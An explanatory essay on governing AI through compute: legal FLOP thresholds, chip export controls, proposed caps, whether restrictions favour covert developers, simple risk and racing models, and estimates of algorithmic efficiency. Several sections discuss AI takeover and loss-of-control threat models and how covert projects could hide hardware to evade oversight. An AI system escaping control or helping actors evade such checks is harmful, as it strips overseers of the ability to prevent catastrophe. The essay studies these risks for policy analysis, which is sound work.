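# How much compute future AI needs, and whether restricting its development lowers risk

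## What compute restrictions are and what they assume

Compute is the computation that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems, together with the hardware that supplies it. A compute restriction is a rule that limits, licenses or monitors AI development by the amount of compute a developer uses or owns. These rules, which are only a few years old, appeal to people who want to slow or stop dangerous AI work because inspectors can count chips and find data centres but can't track ideas in the same way. Their effect depends on how much compute a dangerous system will need. A restriction can reach nearly everyone able to build such a system if it needs so much compute that only a handful of companies and states could do so. If it needs little, the restriction may mostly stop developers who obey rules.

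### What compute does and how to measure it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts by exposing the model to data. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Research experiments are trial runs in which developers compare methods before committing to a long, costly run.

Developing a new AI system takes compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. By the group's earlier estimate, most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher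 at Anthropic, who explains that a lab wants to know it has the right algorithm before it commits to a large run. The size of the final run therefore understates the compute needed to create a new system. Compute intensity is a fuller measure because it includes both the training and the experiments needed to build a system of a given capability.

The unit for a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the size of a run is its total of FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a simple conversion. An Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion FLOP per second and a week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The newer Nvidia H100 manages about 10^15 FLOP per second, and analysts use it as a yardstick for hardware of all kinds, the H100-equivalent. Real training runs do not keep chips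 fully busy. Suppose they reach 40% of peak speed. Then 10,000 H100s working for ten weeks perform

10,000 × (10 × 604,800 seconds) × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is close to the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI has since grown beyond that scale. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

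### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

The standard case for governing AI through hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). It starts from three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy and share a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model, but chips are physical objects. The case rests on four properties of chips that follow from their being physical or from how the industry makes them.

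Compute is *detectable*, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is *excludable*, because a supplier can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas anyone can use a published algorithm. It is *quantifiable*, meaning that developers and regulators can measure it, report it and verify the reports. Its *supply chain is concentrated*. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that fabrication depends on, so a government that wants to control the flow of chips has few firms to monitor.

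The largest sites are the easiest to detect. The survey *Largest AI Data Center* located 5.2 million operational H100-equivalents as of March 2026, about 26% of the 20.2 million that manufacturers had sold through 2025. It targeted the largest data centres and, by its own estimate, missed few of them. Roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity lies outside the survey, though others may know where it is.

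Sastry and colleagues list several threats to compute restrictions, including progress in algorithms and hardware, evasion, and narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. They also advise against regulating small-scale computing.

### Three kinds of restriction

The mildest kind of restriction is a threshold that triggers duties but forbids nothing. A developer who trains a model above a certain size must, for example, notify an authority, test the model or publish a safety plan.

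A second kind of restriction controls who may buy chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls act before any training begins and do not rely on developers to report their runs. They are also blunt, because the same chips can be used for training, inference or experiments, so restricting sales restricts all three.

The third kind of restriction is a cap, which forbids training runs above a given size. Sastry and colleagues discuss a physical version, in which manufacturers would limit the speed of connections between chips so that buyers could not join the chips into a very large cluster. They also discuss multiparty control, where a risky run could start only if several parties consented. They present these as illustrations, and disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable. Caps are still only proposals,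 and the most ambitious is an international halt.

### The thresholds in law

The European Union has the lowest threshold in force. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the AI Act's rule on the most capable models, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The EU kept this threshold when it amended the Act in 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than presumed. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It has been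 able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the threshold reflected 2023 technology and that tens of models would exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first US threshold in October 2023, requiring companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the threshold. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety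 Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in 2027, and IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how a March 2026 amendment brought it into line with California's law. Illinois followed with a similar law, whose first requirements take effect in January 2027 and audit requirements a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but do not cap the size of a training run. A draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

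### How large the biggest runs are

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run with a reasonably well-founded public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is fifty times the EU threshold and five times the American one. The biggest models of 2026 probably used more. The forum analysis *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts them at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and gives Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the most likely example. A comment on another forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, reaches a similar scale by working out how big a model must be to make good use of 10^27 FLOP. Both estimates are inferred from hardware and model size, not from developers' disclosures.

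The older thresholds are small relative to what current hardware can do. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest single site could complete more than 20 such runs every month. At 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP per run, that site could reach the EU's threshold in less than a day.

The number of models that have crossed each line is harder to establish. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 at or above 10^25 FLOP. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that also draws on Epoch's data, counted only about 18 in May 2026, three of them above 10^26. One of the three was GPT-4.5, which Epoch's earlier table had put at 6.4 × 10^25. The sources probably disagree because developers disclose little. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores, a method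 that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Compute is easy to quantify with access to the developer's or cloud provider's records, but much harder without it.

### A first filter, and the objection to it

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available "initial filter" for finding models that deserve a regulator's attention. Their main reason is that compute tracks capability. More compute reliably lowers a model's prediction error, a measured regularity known as a scaling law, and lower error tends to bring more capability. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Because using more compute costs more, a compute threshold spares small firms. They think evaluations of the model itself, rather than its training compute, should determine which safety measures a developer must finally take.

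The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. Some of the evidence since then is on Hooker's side. Transformer notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a related point when vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove ["equally or even more dangerous"](a)

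 than the large models it covered, in words that CSIS quotes.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper misdescribes what thresholds are for. They concede that some large models are harmless and some small ones are not, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires. Such errors are tolerable in a filter if there is a further check, such as the Commission's power in Europe to designate smaller models. The reply works less well for a cap. A regulator who relies on a cap has no further check on the models below it, so the rule fails each time a dangerous model needs little compute.

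There is also disagreement about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the total. Yet they report that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The EU counts compute used for such work towards its threshold, and so does California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Compute counts can also leave out experiments. A Michigan bill that CSIS describes would cover developers based on their total spending on models over a year, which could include the trial runs that led to a cheap final one.

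Any fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes this worry about the 10^26 figure. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who trains with less compute generally gets a less capable model. This holds for a given algorithm but becomes less reliable as algorithms improve.

### The assumption they share

Thresholds, chip controls and caps can stop everyone from building a dangerous system only if building it takes more compute than any actor can obtain without the authorities noticing. If it takes less, a developer can stay under the threshold, use chips that get past the export controls, or exceed the cap undetected.

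Neither quantity is known. C falls as algorithms improve, and U depends on how much of the world's hardware the authorities can observe. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The units above show roughly how much depends on C. With chips running at 40% of peak speed, a ten-week run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 410,000 H100s, or 2% of all the AI computing capacity sold through 2025. A run of 10^25 FLOP of the same length takes about 4,100 H100s, or 0.02%.

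## How a restriction can lower or raise risk

A compute restriction lowers risk if it stops every developer capable of building a dangerous system, because then nobody builds one. The effect is harder to judge when the restriction stops only some of them. The developers it misses will probably be the more secretive ones, because a company that reports its training runs and admits inspectors is easier to stop than one that hides. Critics of bans and pauses conclude that a restriction can leave the world in more danger than before.

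### The selection argument

The argument that a restriction can raise risk has three premises: the restriction stops careful developers more often than careless ones, some careless developer builds the dangerous system anyway, and that system is more likely to cause a catastrophe than a careful developer's would have been.

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) puts the objection to a ban most bluntly: "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. The essay replies to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that had called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and names China, North Korea, Iran, criminal organisations and terrorist groups as the likely beneficiaries of a ban. China has large AI companies and data centres, while a criminal group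 would have to rent or steal hardware. How many of these countries and groups could build ASI depends on how much compute it takes.

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, gives a fuller version. Belrose, an AI researcher, assumes that one or more Western countries pause while others continue, and predicts that illegal labs will form inside the pausing countries and use hardware abroad to escape detection. The researchers who care least about safety will join labs based elsewhere, which they can do remotely. Governments outside the pause will invest in AI to get ahead while it lasts. These predictions support the first two premises better than the third. On the third, Belrose writes only that illegal labs would "presumably" put much less emphasis on safety.

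AI companies make the argument too. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". One sceptical reader asked which less cautious actors the company had in mind, which is a fair question because the argument depends on them. Many in the United States would name China. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China.

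Most of these objections are to a restriction that one country or company adopts alone. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The AI critic Gary Marcus opposed it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), calling a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind", but he was open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. He also liked an alternative wording by Anthony Aguirre, which would let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control those systems. Such a rule weakens the first premise because it gives careful developers a legal way to continue. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs near the frontier, in several countries, to agree, according to the Council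 on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A restriction might let one careless developer through and stop twenty others who would each have run some risk of catastrophe. Critics also need to show that the extra danger from the developers who remain outweighs the danger avoided by stopping the others.

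### The arithmetic

Four quantities are enough to make the comparison. A is the arrival probability, the chance that anyone builds the dangerous system before people know how to make it safe. The covert share, s, is the fraction of those arrivals in which a covert project gets there first, meaning an effort to build prohibited AI in secret, whether by a state, a company or a small group. The chance of catastrophe is c1 if an open developer arrives first and c2 if a covert one does. Then

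Risk = A × [(1 − s) × c1 + s × c2].

The expression in square brackets is the average danger of an arrival. A restriction should reduce A. The selection effect increases s, which makes the average arrival more dangerous whenever c2 is larger than c1.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose c1 is 0.2, c2 is 0.5, and a restriction raises the covert share from 5% to 80%.

| Case | A | s | Average danger of an arrival | Risk |
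|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.215 | 0.19 |
| Restriction that prevents most arrivals | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Restriction that prevents few arrivals | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The selection effect is equally severe in both restricted cases, making the average arrival about twice as dangerous as before. Yet one restriction halves the risk and the other raises it by more than half. A restriction lowers risk if it cuts the arrival probability by a larger factor than it raises the average danger of an arrival. The break-even point is where A times 0.44 equals the original risk of 0.1935, which gives A = 0.44. (The two figures match by coincidence.) To lower risk here, a restriction has to prevent slightly more than half of all arrivals.

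A higher covert share does not by itself make a restriction harmful, since the share can rise just because open developers have stopped. In the example, without a restriction, open developers have a 0.855 chance of arriving first and covert ones have a 0.045 chance. If a restriction stops every open developer and leaves the covert chance at 0.045, the covert share rises to 100%, but the risk falls by almost 90%, to 0.045 × 0.5, or about 0.02.

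A restriction therefore raises risk only if it makes covert arrivals more likely in absolute terms, and by enough to outweigh the open arrivals it prevents. In the bad case above, the chance of a covert arrival rises from 0.045 to 0.56, which adds 0.26 to the risk, while the fall in open arrivals removes only 0.14. Covert arrivals could become more likely even if covert developers got no better at their work, because a covert project that would have come second now has time to come first. They could also become less likely if the restriction deprives covert developers of chips or of published research they would have copied. Which effect is larger depends on how much hardware covert developers can hide and on who obeys the rules.

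The formula treats c1 and c2 as fixed, but a restriction may change them. Belrose argues that a pause would make safety research worse, since researchers could test their ideas only on older, weaker models, and that a sudden catch-up after the pause would leave less time to correct mistakes. These effects would raise c1, though it would fall if researchers used the time well. The formula also omits the benefits that people forgo while they wait and the dangers of enforcement. Belrose opposes even a fully global pause, arguing that the institutions able to enforce one could bring about a permanent tyranny.

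### Are covert developers more dangerous?

If c1 and c2 are equal, the covert share drops out of the formula and risk is A times c1. Any restriction that makes arrival less likely then lowers risk, whichever developers it stops. The more dangerous covert developers are compared with open ones, the further a restriction has to lower A to break even. With the same covert shares as before and a starting arrival probability of 0.9, it has to lower A to 0.53 if covert developers are twice as dangerous, 0.26 if they are five times as dangerous, and 0.16 if they are ten times as dangerous.

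Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that there is almost no gap. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the book's online supplement, says that nobody is remotely close to being able to control a superintelligence and calls its development "a race to suicide". On this view, c1 and c2 are both close to 1, and a careful developer's lead is worth nothing. The page also disputes the premise that someone careless will press on. It argues that people who expect a country to defect are picturing leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of death, whereas leaders who expected certain death would want to join the ban and help enforce it. This argument depends on governments coming to share a belief that many AI developers reject.

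Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among those who reject it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. In the formula, this means c1 can be far below c2. He therefore considers a pause undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also wants international coordination, continued controls on chip exports, and laws that limit the pace of development. These positions are consistent because a slower pace gives careful developers time to lower c1, while export controls are meant to keep rivals from overtaking them.

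The selection argument is therefore strongest for people who are optimistic about careful developers. Someone who puts c1 at 0.02 and c2 at 0.5 should support a restriction only if it would be very effective. Someone who puts c1 at 0.5 has much less reason to worry about selection, because c2 can be at most twice as large.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), gives a rough idea of how much difference care could make. It estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7% in a world with the most political will to prevent one, and at 75% in a world where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These are one person's judgements. They also can't simply be used as c1 and c2, because the 7% applies to a world that takes the danger far more seriously than today's does. Open developers who are racing one another would presumably fall between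 the two estimates, and the gap between them and a covert project would be less than tenfold.

A commenter in the forum discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* gives another reason to think the gap is small. If a sufficiently capable AI can work out how to make AI safe, whoever is in the lead will have it do so, since even an unscrupulous developer doesn't want to lose control. If the problem is really hard, it makes no difference who fails to solve it. The commenter has a point about these two extremes but leaves out the cases between them. A solution might exist but require an extra year of testing and a willingness to discard a promising model. A careful developer would accept that and a careless one might not, so who gets there first matters most in this case.

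The risk from a covert developer also depends on the kind of catastrophe. A covert developer shares everyone else's interest in not losing control of the AI. But a developer could keep control and use the AI to seize power. Good engineering doesn't protect against that, and c2 could be very high for a criminal group or an aggressive state. The concern applies to open developers too. Readers of *When AI builds itself* complained that Anthropic had not addressed the power it might acquire.

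Covert projects will probably take less care. Secrecy rules out most independent checks. Anthropic, for instance, now has outside evaluators working inside the company with the same kind of access as employees, which a project hiding from inspectors can't easily arrange. Nor can a covert project publish its failures and ask others for help. The longer it runs, the more likely it is to be discovered, which gives its staff a reason to skip tests. And if Belrose is right about who would leave for less regulated labs, few of those staff will be inclined to object.

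A restriction may lower risk because a project that has to hide its hardware will probably have less of it. The project will run fewer experiments and improve its models more slowly, which gives its staff more time to notice that something is going wrong. When it succeeds, it will also have fewer chips for running copies of the finished system than a developer working openly, who may lose control of a system in a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

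The comparison also has to reflect how open developers actually behave. Amodei concedes that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real". c1 also has to cover everything that follows an open arrival, including the careless developers who arrive second. Mindplex expects a benevolent superintelligence to neutralise the rogue ones. If it can't, an early success by a careful developer only postpones the danger, and c1 is higher than that developer's own safety record suggests.

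Overall, c2 is probably larger than c1, though the gap may be small for loss of control. A small, slow covert project could even be safer than open development if the open developers are racing hard enough.

### How rivalry affects caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each of n teams gets a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety, here called q, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus q, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability q and causes a disaster with probability 1 − q. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

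Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them choose the same q, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers q by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, instead of watching a rival win, is worth q × e to it, so it gains ε × qe/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and on those occasions its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when gain and loss are equal, at q = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore

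1 − µ/(en)

if µ is less than en, and zero otherwise. With µ and e both at 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance.

A restriction that removes some competitors from the race to build advanced AI can make the remaining ones more careful and make that AI less likely to be built. A team with no rivals would gain nothing by skimping on safety, though a covert team might still rush to finish before it is discovered.

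The risk also depends on which teams remain, because enmity (e) counts for as much in the formula as the number of teams. Three teams with e = 0.5 face a 33% chance of disaster, while two teams with e = 1 face 50%. A restriction that turned a commercial contest among three teams into a contest between two hostile states could therefore raise the risk, even though it removed a competitor. In this version of the selection effect, teams cut corners only because of rivalry, not because they are careless by nature.

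Knowing about rivals can raise the risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, the chance of disaster at µ = e = 1 rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes more risks. Secrecy is a reason to distrust covert projects, but in this respect it lowers the risk. Although fewer teams are usually safer, adding teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the model gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

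Armstrong and colleagues assume that some team always finishes, so their model can't show whether a restriction would prevent the system altogether.

### How the most optimistic developer decides

The number of developers also affects whether anyone goes ahead. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates how much good the action would do and acts if the estimate is positive. Some estimates are too high and some too low. The action happens if even one estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. In one of their examples, each of twenty countries can cool the planet by spraying aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and the temperature drops.

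If the action's true value is −1, meaning that it is harmful, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be good. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50% for four people and 97% for twenty.

If the action is building a dangerous AI, this probability corresponds to A. Cutting the number of capable developers from twenty to four would nearly halve it, but only if the restriction removes developers without regard to their opinions. If it removes the sixteen most cautious, none of whom would have built the system anyway, the probability stays at 97%. A restriction that relies on voluntary compliance may come close to this second case, because the most optimistic developer is the least likely to see a reason to obey.

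Bostrom and colleagues assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, which means c1 equals c2. So the unilateralist's curse is a reason to want fewer developers even if covert developers are no more dangerous than others.

Their claim has met objections. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse does not affect every group, since people who know they can be wrong will hold back. Bostrom and colleagues had themselves calculated that, under their assumptions, each member of a group of four should act only if they estimate the value to be above 1. In the example above, this would cut the chance of a mistake from about 50% to about 9%. Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record does not clearly support their advice to defer to the group. The first objection offers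 limited reassurance about AI because it assumes that developers want only the common good and correct for their own optimism, whereas AI companies also have profits at stake.

One historical case in the paper is about fear of a less scrupulous rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat was smaller than it had seemed. A careful AI developer can make the same mistake by overestimating how close careless developers are.

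## Algorithmic efficiency and how long a compute limit lasts

How close a careless developer is to building a dangerous system depends largely on how much compute the system requires. Better algorithms keep lowering that amount while a limit set in FLOP stays fixed, so how long the limit works depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Estimates of that rate differ enormously.

### How researchers measure efficiency

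Researchers infer gains in algorithmic efficiency by comparing models that perform equally well and working out how much less compute the newer ones took. If a new method needs a third of the compute that last year's method needed for the same result, efficiency has tripled. The term usually covers better training data as well as better algorithms.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes two ways to make the comparison. The simpler one is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. The slope is the yearly reduction in compute. Few models sit near any one level, so the slopes are noisy. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Comparing only these two models would imply an efficiency gain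 of 5^12 a year, or more than 200 million-fold.

The alternative is to fit one equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because within each family Meta had applied the same recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted that much extra capability from compute alone would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

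The equation's weak point is k, because estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary widely. Two of the Llama families give a gain of four- or fivefold, the third gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The equation also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

### The estimates

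*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024), the usual reference point, used models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI reports that, with updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes two other estimates close to the central figure: a guess by Amodei of about fourfold a year, and a calculation of about threefold a year from the falling price of open models.

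Other recent estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, fits lines to the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025. The median slope gives 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 figure, that guess includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful one.

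MIRI measures how little compute later developers need to reach a capability level that someone else has already reached. A covert project trying to reproduce a known system would be doing the same, so this kind of estimate is better suited to judging how long a compute limit lasts than an estimate of progress at the frontier. However, this kind of estimate also depends the most on a few data points.

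A controlled experiment gives a much lower number. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) took a published model recipe and a public body of training text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained new models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 raised efficiency about 15-fold, or 1.57 times a year. Better text alone raised it 12-fold, and better recipes alone 3.7-fold.

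The experiment has the advantage of comparing methods directly. In the observational estimates, the effect of better methods is hard to separate from that of more compute because the two rose together. The 2024 paper also assumed, wrongly, that every lab had equally good software at any given date. Ho reports a calculation by the researcher Parker Whitfill that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. But the experiment used only public methods, tested its models on fairly easy questions and left out post-training. Threefold a year is a reasonable working figure for pre-training, and the total including post-training is probably higher.

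### Gains that appear only at large scale

Taken at face value, the 2024 estimate means training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same error. They tested

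- activation functions, the formulas that artificial neurons apply to their inputs;
- positional encodings, which tell the model the order of the words;
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range;
- learning-rate schedules, which set how fast the model changes during training;
- optimisers, the procedures that adjust the parameters.

Most of these changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one piece at a time) to the Transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models), they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the savings partly overlap.

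Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, raise efficiency about 2-fold, better data about 3-fold, and better ways of splitting text into units about 1.6-fold. This brings the total to about 76-fold and leaves a 290-fold gap unexplained.

They attribute this to some inventions saving more compute in larger training runs. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high error level to 29-fold at a lower one. Removing several improvements made since 2017 from a modern Transformer barely changed how it scaled. They identified one other invention whose benefit depends on scale, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The earlier rule, from 2020,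 recommended too little data, which wastes little compute in small runs and more in large ones.

Extrapolating their estimates to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, gives efficiency gains of 352-fold from the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the better division of compute and about 2.6-fold from everything else. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and the better division of compute, whose gains both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that they attribute to a decade of hardware progress.

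Small actors have therefore gained much less from better algorithms than the headline figures would imply. Past rates are also a poor guide to the future because they depend on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer. Forecasting how soon a covert project could build a given system requires estimating how much methods will improve on today's, and a rate measured against the methods of 2012 may greatly overstate that improvement.

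Small actors can still benefit, though. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old method and a new one perform equally well at 10^24 FLOP, and that beyond this point a tenfold increase in compute with the new method improves performance as much as a hundredfold increase with the old one. A capability that took 10^27 FLOP would then take about 3 × 10^25, so actors with a thirtieth of the compute could reach it. More inventions of this kind would lower the requirement towards 10^24 FLOP but never below it. Someone limited to 10^23 FLOP would have to wait for inventions that help at smaller scales.

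The scale at which the gains begin therefore matters a great deal. The paper's "large" scale is modest by current standards, since 16 H100s running at 35% of their peak speed would perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about four weeks. A hidden project of that size could benefit from both inventions.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates the evidence when it treats it as conclusively shown that past progress favoured large scales. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and lower for LSTMs, so the figure for 2023 is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude. They also don't cover any invention after 2023. Better data may even favour small actors. The Dwarkesh Podcast suggests this is because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb it.

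### Who reaches a capability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) considers what happens when better hardware and better algorithms make training cheaper for everybody. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

They distinguish two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that the same amount of money buys more performance, so those who could already afford the best models can now build better ones. Suppose a dangerous capability, X, appears above a certain level of performance. The largest developers reach it first. By the time a smaller company can train a model with X, the largest developers may have moved on to a more dangerous capability, Y. Individuals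 and academic groups get X even later.

This order gives defenders some time. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use the term "critical period" for the time between the first developer reaching a capability and many others reproducing it. During this period, the first developer can warn the government, and others can prepare. If X is skill at breaking into computers, the leading developers can use their stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. They can also run more copies of their models than a small attacker can. These defenses work only if the developers test for X, notice it and tell someone.

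A lead in AI performance is worth less in some fields than in others. Where extra performance stops being useful, the leaders gain no further advantage and everyone else catches up. Attack may also be easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example that if someone used an AI model to design a toxic agent, even a better model might not easily find a cure.

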